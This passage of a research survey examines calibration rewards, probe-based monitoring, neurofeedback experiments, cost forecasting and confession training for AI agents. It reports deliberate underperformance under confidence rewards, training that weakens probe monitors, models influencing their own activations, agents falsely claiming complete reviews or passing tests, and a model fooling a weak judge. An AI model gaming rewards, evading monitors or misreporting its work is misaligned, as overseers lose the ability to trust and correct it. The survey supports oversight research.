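| Rewarded for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by at most about a point. Rewarding correctness alone made calibration on the unfamiliar sets worse than before training.

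The model also learned, to some extent, to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On similar questions, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time with the combined reward, compared with 50%, no better than chance, with the reward for correctness alone.

The prompt for the combined reward also asked the model to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence. This helped, but the reward mattered more. Adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for correctness reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the model given the combined reward raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

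The classifier, a second language model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, did nearly as well. With such a classifier, a developer can get most of the improvement without scoring the agent on its stated confidence, although running two models takes more computation.

Calibration was still poor on unfamiliar questions, with an error of 0.21. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers, for a total of more than 100%. All of these tests used single questions, and an agent's confidence over a long run may be harder to train.

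### When models gave up on hard questions

Damani and colleagues had shown by argument that a badly designed reward could favour deliberate failure. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn this strategy in training, and calls it confidence reward hacking.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a range of rewards on four sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them. The last three columns come from questions about supplied texts, with some of the texts removed.

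| Reward | Hard problems, BigMath | Easy problems, DeepMath | Easy, texts | Medium, texts | Hard, texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 31.2 | 51.1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

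When the model was rewarded on the Brier score alone, it almost entirely stopped answering correctly, as the theory predicts. With the reward from Damani and colleagues, accuracy stayed close to that of the model rewarded only for correctness.

Doubling the Brier penalty has the same effect as halving the point for correctness, so deliberate failure gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below 50%. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%. The results on the text questions fit these figures. The logarithmic score reduced accuracy more, and both rewards reduced it most on hard questions. With the doubled Brier score, the model gave about 16% fewer correct answers to easy questions and 54% fewer to hard ones.

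Near the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 instead of guessing. The model rewarded only for correctness answered a fifth of the hard text questions correctly, so answering "Unknown" meant losing guesses that would sometimes have been right. A guess with an accurate confidence of 0.2 is more useful than "Unknown" because the developer can either check it or ignore it. Still, one could defend "Unknown" as an honest answer, and Tan and colleagues leave open whether developers should prefer it.

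The selective losses could also be hard to notice, because overall accuracy may still rise if the model improves on easy questions while giving up on hard ones. A developer who trains on confidence should track accuracy at each difficulty level.

The model did not always learn to fail when the reward gave it an incentive to. On hard BigMath problems, where it had only about a one-in-three chance of success, the doubled Brier score barely changed its accuracy. On DeepMath, the same reward eliminated correct answers even to easy problems. Tan and colleagues do not explain when a model learns to exploit the incentive, so one successful run does not show that the reward is safe.

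### Designing a safer confidence reward

Tan and colleagues give a simple test for the loophole. It applies to rewards that already make honest confidence the best report, and that give more for confident correct answers and less for confident wrong ones. Such a reward closes the loophole if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero. The reward from Damani and colleagues passes because both answers earn 0. The doubled Brier score fails because the correct answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0.

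A reward can fail this test and still be usable if it encourages the model to give up only on questions it would almost certainly get wrong. When Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of the logarithmic score to about a fifth, failing deliberately increased the reward only where the chance of success was roughly 1% or less. Accuracy returned to the level of the model rewarded for correctness.

A developer can also choose which kind of error the reward penalises more. The Brier score treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. If the true chance of being correct is 0.7, stating 0.9 or 0.5 loses an average of 0.04 compared with stating 0.7. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. With this reward, stating 0.9 loses 0.13 and stating 0.5 loses 0.05, so overconfidence is penalised more. Such a reward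 might suit a harness that calls a person when confidence is low, because an overconfident agent would not trigger the call.

Across most models and datasets, rewards that penalised overconfidence more produced less overconfident models. But the cautious reward cut accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%, even though it has no loophole. The proof shows which strategy earns the most reward, but training may not reach that strategy, as with penalties for overspending a budget. The shape of the reward also affects how well the model learns.

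*UCPO* (2026) adjusts the reward during training. It compares confident and uncertain attempts in separate groups, and changes the weight on uncertainty based on how much the model has improved and how hard the question is. The paper reports better calibration on mathematics and general tasks.

### Rewarding a model for judging itself

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly train a model's stated confidence to match its internal confidence, which they estimate from how often its sampled responses agree. A model that gives the same wrong date in 19 of 20 attempts and states 95% confidence would be faithful by this measure, although it is badly calibrated. The reward therefore also includes terms for correctness and ordinary calibration.

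The new part of the method rewards the model for knowing how faithful it has been. The model gives a confidence figure with each sentence of its response, and software calculates the share F of sentences whose figure is close to the estimated internal confidence. The model also predicts this share. If its prediction is P, the accuracy of its self-judgement is

Z = 1 − (P − F)².

As in the budget experiments, training reinforces responses that score above the average for their question. If a response has above-average faithfulness, Liu and colleagues multiply the part of the training signal that comes from faithfulness by 1 + Z. If eight of ten sentences have faithful figures, a prediction of 0.8 gives a Z of 1 and doubles that part of the signal, while a prediction of 0.3 gives a Z of 0.75 and multiplies it by 1.75.

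This rule gives no reward for an accurate prediction if the response is less faithful than average. Otherwise, a model could earn the reward by being unfaithful in every sentence, which would make its performance easy to predict. Deliberately wrong answers create a similar problem.

The researchers trained models with the method on a single dataset and tested them on ten tasks. The method preserved task accuracy and, in the best case, improved results by 63% over standard reinforcement learning. The trained models also predicted their own performance better.

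One weakness is that the standard comes from the model itself, so training could in principle close the gap by making its answers more uniform instead of making its stated confidence more accurate. The terms for correctness and calibration discourage this when the uniform answer is wrong.

### Training on internal readings

A developer who distrusts an agent's stated confidence might score a probe's output instead, but training can also change the activations the probe reads.

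In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied this for Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. They used readings from probes, which detect concepts in a model's internal activity, to train image classifiers and language models with up to 32 billion parameters. The training substantially reduced unwanted behaviour, including flattery and cheating, and preserved task performance. In some experiments the original probe became less reliable, but a new probe fitted to the trained model could usually detect the concept again.

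Training favours whatever raises the score, and a change in how the model represents a concept can do that. Such changes do not require any intention to hide something, so Fel and colleagues avoid the word "obfuscation".

A lower monitor reading does not necessarily mean better behaviour. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found that training runs that differed only in their random seed had the same near-zero median reading but ended with cheating rates between 9% and 93%.

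Suppose the invoice agent's developer trains it with a reward for low readings from a probe for doubt. Before training, 90% of repairs with a reading below 0.2 worked. After training, almost every repair has a reading below 0.2, but only 60% of them work. The agent looks more certain, but a low reading is now weaker evidence that a repair works. The developer can discover this only by checking the repairs, preferably with tests that weren't used in training.

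The Goodfire results are also a reason not to rule out such training. The readings helped reduce behaviour the developers did not want, and a separate check of behaviour could confirm the reduction. It would be a mistake to use one probe both as the training target and as the only evidence that training worked.

### Showing a model its own activations

A harness could also show the agent a probe's reading as a status signal, without training the agent on it. If the invoice agent saw "doubt: 0.6" after a step, could it lower that number without becoming more confident in its repair? The closest experiments adapt neurofeedback, a neuroscience technique in which people watch a live measure of their brain activity and try to change it.

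In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models a series of sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1. To produce each label, they averaged the model's activations as it processed the sentence and measured the average's position along a chosen direction. They did not explain the labels in the prompt.

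Some directions were easier to interpret than others. One separated moral from immoral sentences. The rest came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and most of these had no obvious meaning.

In the first task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. Its accuracy rose with more examples. It learned the moral direction fastest and did better on directions that accounted for more of the variation. Its performance stayed well below the theoretical best possible from the activations. Li and colleagues conclude that models can report only a small part of their internal activity.

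In the second task, the model had to write a sentence that would produce a given label. Models could shift their activations in the requested direction, and the effect was generally stronger in larger models and deeper layers. Llama-3.1-70B could sometimes push its activations beyond their usual range.

In the third task, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could not choose its words. It still shifted its activations, but much less than when it wrote the sentence itself. The effect was close to zero in the early layers.

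These results matter for probes because the moral direction could serve as a simple monitor. Li and colleagues warn that models might learn to affect such monitors, and recommend basing them on directions that are harder for models to control. They expect the degree of control in practice to fall between that seen in the second and third tasks, probably closer to the second, because models can usually phrase their output in many ways.

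### Could the text explain the results?

A model could do the first two tasks without observing its own activations. A person who read the examples could notice that label 1 went with kind behaviour, predict the next label and write another kind sentence. If a model did the same, its activations would shift because it was processing different words. Even a label based on an obscure direction depends on the sentence, so a model might learn to predict it from patterns in the text. Li and colleagues say they do not claim to have found abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

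The third task is harder to explain this way, because the researchers supplied the final sentence. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) suggest in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that the model may still have been planning to write a kind or unkind sentence, and that its activations could have reflected that plan while it processed the supplied words. The examples had already shown which kind of sentence to plan.

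A later paper, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), found further signs that models can report their internal states. The researchers gave models questions with two competing answers, such as a known fact and a user's false claim. They measured how easily they could decode each answer from the activations, then asked the models to predict which was dominant. The models often did much better than chance, but the experiment did not ask them to change how easily each answer could be decoded.

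### Fifty turns with the same sentence

Aoki and colleagues designed a test in which a model could not raise its score by changing its wording. They told the model that it was playing a game and should maximise its score, but that it must write only one specified sentence. After each of 50 turns, the model received a score from 0 to 100, based on a probe of its activations from that sentence. The model could in principle try different internal states and keep those that scored well.

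The researchers used sentences about films, moral behaviour and facts. Their probes measured whether the activations looked positive or negative, acceptable or unacceptable, and true or false. The game had three versions: one gave higher scores for higher probe readings, one gave higher scores for lower readings, and one gave random scores.

The model writes the same sentence in the first two versions, so different wording cannot explain a difference between them. The score does not reveal what the probe measures, so someone who read the whole conversation could not work out which internal state would score higher.

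The random scores were an important control. In the film test, the average middle-layer reading rose over the 50 turns in all three versions, including the one where lower readings got higher scores. A researcher who had run only the first version might have concluded that the model was controlling the reading.

Aoki and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, at five depths in each. They made 120 comparisons, covering both the probe's readings and the models' own descriptions of the sentence. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant difference in the expected direction in 45 of them.

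Of these 45 results, 24 came from the film sentences, out of a possible 40, and only 8 from the factual sentences. Qwen3-8B produced 19 of a possible 30, the larger Qwen3-32B produced 6, and the two Llama models produced 10 each. There was no sign here that larger models had more control.

All the effects were small, at less than half a standard deviation for the probe's readings. Some differences also went the wrong way. With moral sentences, Qwen3-32B had higher readings at four of the five depths when the score rewarded lower ones. The one-sided tests gave p-values of at least 0.997 in these cases, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

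The scores themselves might explain some of these differences. A sentence with a reading of 0.7 gets a score of 70 in one version and 30 in the other. A conversation full of high scores may produce more positive activations than one full of low scores, even if the model is not controlling them. Testing this would require showing one group of models the scores that another group had received.

Models also did not follow the instruction perfectly, writing exactly the required sentence 93.7% of the time. These deviations probably do not explain the main results, because Qwen3-8B followed the instruction most reliably and still produced the most significant differences.

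Telling the models that a probe was scoring their activations did not help. Of the 120 comparisons, 38 were significant, and the effects were again small. The models still did not know which property the probe measured.

### What the fixed sentence leaves untested

Aoki and colleagues point out that success in their game would be evidence of control, but a model that fails may still have the ability. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, and models released since are far more capable. The probes measured tone, morality and truth, so the results may not apply to a probe for doubt.

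The researchers also turned off the Qwen models' reasoning mode. A model that could reason between turns might compare its scores and test different approaches more systematically. But its reasoning would also add text, which could change the activations for the fixed sentence that followed. A test with reasoning would therefore need to separate the effect of that text from direct control of the activations.

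The most important gap in the evidence is the effect of training. The models in both neurofeedback experiments had to learn within one conversation, with their weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning could repeat the game thousands of times and strengthen whatever raised the score, so an effect too small to matter after 50 turns might grow. Nobody has yet combined the fixed sentence with such training. Small effects in conversation are therefore weak evidence that a probe's reading would stay reliable if a developer rewarded the agent for changing it.

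## Do the signals help the people overseeing the agent?

An agent's report about itself helps an overseer only if it is accurate and arrives while the overseer can still act on it. If the agent admits failure after using its whole budget, the report is accurate but comes too late to save any tokens. If it reports success when it has failed, the overseer may use the faulty work.

### Asking an agent what the rest of the job will cost

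In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can predict their own resource use partway through a task. They recorded an agent working on a task, then replayed the recording to the same model, pausing after every turn except the last. At each pause, they told the model how much it had used, and it had to either give a range for how much more it needed or report that it could no longer finish within the budget.

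Making the forecasts in a replay kept them and the tokens they use from changing the run. It also meant the agent risked nothing by raising an alarm, because the run was already over.

If a run succeeded and really needed R more tokens, a range from L to H scores

1 − (H − L) / R

if it contains R, and 0 if it doesn't. The score can't fall below 0. Suppose the invoice agent needs another 20,000 tokens. A range of 16,000 to 26,000 contains that figure and is half as wide as the figure itself, so it scores 0.5. A range of 12,000 to 18,000 is tighter but misses, and scores 0. A range of 5,000 to 30,000 also scores 0, because it is too wide to be useful. So does declaring the task impossible.

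The researchers tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, Search-R1 is a set of questions that require searching, and SWE-bench is a set of software repairs. In Warehouse, the agent runs a simulated electronics supplier with limits on time, storage and spending.

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, ranges that missed the true cost were more often too low than too high. This optimistic bias was stronger in weaker models. In 16 of the 20 combinations, fewer than 40% of the ranges on successful runs contained the true cost.

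Models that did a task well were not always good at forecasting its cost. On Search-R1, Opus answered the most questions (75.8%), but its ranges contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet. The paper reports a weak correlation of about 0.35, but for three different pairs of quantities. In the published results, the correlation between the accuracy of a model's ranges and its ability to tell feasible tasks from impossible ones is 0.33. Task success has a correlation of about 0.45 with each of these abilities, but this covers only 15 combinations of model and task because Warehouse has no success rate.

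### Alarms that come late

In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would have saved little of the budget.

Stated confidence has a similar weakness. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence at every step of long web-research tasks. At the end, a successful run had higher confidence than a failed one 85% of the time. Halfway through, this was true at most 60% of the time, and chance would be 50%. The models were also overconfident at that point. Their confidence averaged 77%, but they succeeded on only 31% of tasks.

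Suppose an overseer had treated confidence below 80% as a warning that a run would fail. Halfway through the runs, 68% of these warnings would have been correct, which is hardly better than the 62% from assuming that every run would fail. At the end, 95% would have been correct, but they would have caught only 46% of the failures.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction. A research agent often drops one line of search for another, so its confidence at step 10 may concern an approach it abandons at step 12. Coding agents change direction less, perhaps because their edits persist. On command-line tasks, confidence halfway through a run ranked successful runs above failed ones 66% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. The invoice agent might therefore give a more useful early warning than a research agent.

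On research tasks, letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low produced more correct answers than making it stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped mid-run. The two approaches used a similar number of steps.

Software can sometimes detect trouble that the agent's confidence does not reflect. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes an agent searching for cats in Seattle on a page whose location field already contained Columbus, Ohio. The agent added "Seattle" without deleting the old text, then kept repeating its actions. Its confidence stayed high, but a monitor that counted repeated actions raised an alarm ten steps before the website environment's own repetition check did.

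An agent's reasoning can also reveal difficulty that its final report leaves out. In *CURA* (2026), an agent wrote "I've been going in circles" during a computer task, then declared the task done. Remarks about changing approach appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long, which explains part of the difference, but ranking runs by their rate of such remarks still placed a failed run above a successful one 76% of the time.

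### Stopping a run on its own alarm

Lin and colleagues also calculated the effect of having software end each run the first time the model declared the task impossible. Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

| Model | Tokens saved, all four environments | Tokens saved, SWE-bench | Tokens saved, Warehouse | False alarms, SWE-bench | False alarms, Warehouse |
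|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 19.5% | 90.9% | 0 | 176 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 50.7% | 70.5% | 0 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 45.2% | 74.3% | 0 | 69 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 7.0% | 85.4% | 0 | 189 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 29.1% | 41.9% | 0 | 50 |

These savings look large given that the alarms usually come late. One reason is that the rule acts on the first alarm, even if the model would have withdrawn it a turn later. Another is that in Warehouse, the researchers set half the goals so that the recorded run missed them. Some of these goals required up to twice as much cash as the agent ended with, so the model could often predict early that the agent would miss them.

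Warehouse also produced 545 of the 562 false alarms, so most of the lost successes were probably in Warehouse. The paper's false-alarm rates, 2.2% to 6.6%, understate the risk of stopping a run that would have succeeded. The rates are calculated per forecast, and one false alarm in ten forecasts is enough to end a run. The total also appears to include forecasts from failed runs, which lowers the rates further.

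Whether ending runs early is worthwhile depends on what the developer would do with the saved tokens. Suppose 40 of 100 invoice runs fail, using 100,000 tokens each, and the rule saves 45% of those tokens but ends three runs that would have succeeded. The 1.8 million tokens saved are enough for 18 more runs, about ten of which should succeed. That is a gain if there are other jobs to do, but not if the three lost jobs were urgent. If the alarm called a person instead of ending the run, a false alarm would only take up that person's time. The published savings don't account for the tokens used to make the forecasts.

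Agents might raise fewer alarms in live use, because if declaring a task impossible ends the run, training on task success could teach an agent never to do it. The replay experiment could not reveal this effect.

### Training an agent to forecast

Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these forecasts on easy Sokoban puzzles. After learning to imitate correct forecasts, it could tell feasible tasks from impossible ones with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. Precise ranges were harder to learn, and the share that contained the amount of resources the model actually went on to use rose from 10.5% before training to 47% after imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

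Coverage can exceed 47%, the point where the paper describes it as levelling off. The same kind of training reached 57% on Search-R1 and 79% for Warehouse costs. Even on Sokoban, a model trained to give ranges extending 1,000 tokens either side of the true figure covered it at least 90% of the time. But a range that wide is of little use to an overseer when the total budget is 2,500 tokens.

Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage taught the model to declare every task impossible. A correct declaration scored 0.2, and half the test cases were impossible, so this strategy scored 0.1 on average. The untrained model scored only 0.02 by attempting real forecasts. Training had raised the model's score, but its declarations would not help an overseer tell which tasks were impossible.

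Forecasting skill also transferred poorly. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their reward. Even a model trained on SWE-bench judged feasibility there correctly only 29% of the time, and none of its predicted ranges contained the true cost.

### Checking the final report

A final report comes too late to save tokens, but it can still stop an overseer from accepting bad work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five reviewing tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems, and compared each agent's final report with a software log of the files it had read. A file counted as read if the agent saw at least one line that appeared nowhere else.

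Even by this generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Agents said the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and disclosed it in only 19.6%. Their tool calls were in their context, so they had the information needed to report correctly.

The false claims hid missed defects. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more (77%), but anyone who read their reports would know that more checking was needed.

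Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough reading laborious, so these rates should not be applied to agents in general. The method is easier to generalise, because a log of opened files is easy to keep and does not depend on what the agent says it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) gives a similar example from a coding session, where an agent reported "All tests pass" although it had never run them.

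Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) checked the final reports of agents that build other agents against records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such admissions, the true rate of false ones could still be above 10%, but an overseer with limited time should check claims of success first.

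Asking an agent for a more formal report, such as a structured record, may not make the report more honest. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model answered questions from 100 logs in which a tool had not yet returned its result. 73 of its answers didn't mention that the result was missing. When the model also had to fill in a structured record, 70 answers left this out. Telling it to be honest reduced the number of omissions to 9.

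### Paying a model to confess

Instructions can lose their effect if training rewards a favourable report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive. After giving its main answer, the model receives a prompt to write a separate report called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes anything it was unsure about.

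Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. If the invoice agent had deleted the failing tests, it would keep the reward for passing and could get more reward by admitting what it did.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect that the model won't deceive the second judge too. If a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time, the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but an honest admission can point to the exact line containing the trick. If the judge accepts that evidence 90% of the time, admitting the trick earns more than denying it.

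OpenAI tested this idea with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and a weak judge that was bad at counting scored both the answer and the confession. The model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. But its confessions became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly every failure.

Across several tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. Going by OpenAI's wording, this appears to be a share of all answers, not just those in which the model misbehaved. In that case, the model would have left about 9% of its faults unconfessed if it misbehaved in half its answers, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth.

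In the 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, its confessions after training were more likely to state that this had made it fail an objective, whereas the earlier ones often expressed uncertainty. This could mean that the model had become more thorough rather than more honest. Most of the remaining missed confessions came from confusion about the instructions or from mistakes the model had not detected, which a reward for honesty cannot make it report.

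The argument for honesty is also weaker when a fault is hard to explain. Suppose the judge would notice a subtle piece of tampering 1% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest account of it and mark it wrong 5% of the time. The model would then get more reward by confessing to a few minor faults and leaving out the tampering. OpenAI's tests gave the model a reason to misbehave in its main answer, but no strong reason to lie in its confession.

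*Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) tested a related method on models that did lie when questioned. The researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes, then asked them about hidden objectives. Questioning identified the hidden objectives with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect detection, compared with 0 for models without the training.

A model may also be honest only where it expects a reward for honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studied models from the o3 family that researchers had trained to hold different beliefs about their grader. A model from late in reinforcement learning broke far fewer promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, although it still broke 9% of them. The belief made much less difference to a model from early in training. Good confessions from a model would therefore not show that its ordinary reports are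 reliable.

### Who should see the reading?

A developer can show a measured figure to the agent, the overseer or both. No published experiment appears to compare all three options using the same agent, so the table shows whether each claim is based on related experiments or on reasoning.

| Who sees it | What it gains | Incentive it creates | What a mismatch with the agent's report reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
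| Agent only | Better use of a budget (experiment) | None to falsify the figure, if nothing else depends on it (reasoning) | Nothing, unless someone later checks a saved log (reasoning) |
| Overseer only | Detection of false reports (experiment) | To change what the software measures, if intervention costs the agent reward (reasoning) | That the report is wrong, but not whether the agent knew (reasoning) |
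| Both | Better use of a budget and a check on reports (reasoning) | The same, and the agent can also aim for a known threshold (reasoning) | That the agent misreported a figure it had received (reasoning) |

Anthropic's task-budget countdown is an agent-only reading, so a developer who wants to check the agent's reports against it needs a separate count.

Hiding the figure from the agent stops it from copying the figure into its report, but does not remove the incentive to manipulate it. If the harness pauses a run after five failed commands, runs that avoid commands that might fail or suppress error messages will finish more often, and reinforcement learning can favour those habits even if the agent never sees the count.

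Showing the count to both the agent and the overseer makes it easier for the agent to keep the count down, because an agent that reads "failed commands: 4" knows that it must avoid another failure. It might do so by working more carefully or by no longer running tests. But a false report is then more informative to the overseer, because the agent had seen the correct figure, unless the harness removed it when summarising the history.

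The *BAGEN* procedure suggests a way to share a figure with an agent and still test its judgement. The developer shows the invoice agent that it has used 61,000 tokens, then asks how many more it will need. The agent cannot copy that answer from the status line, and if the run finishes, the overseer can compare the forecast with the number of additional tokens the agent used.
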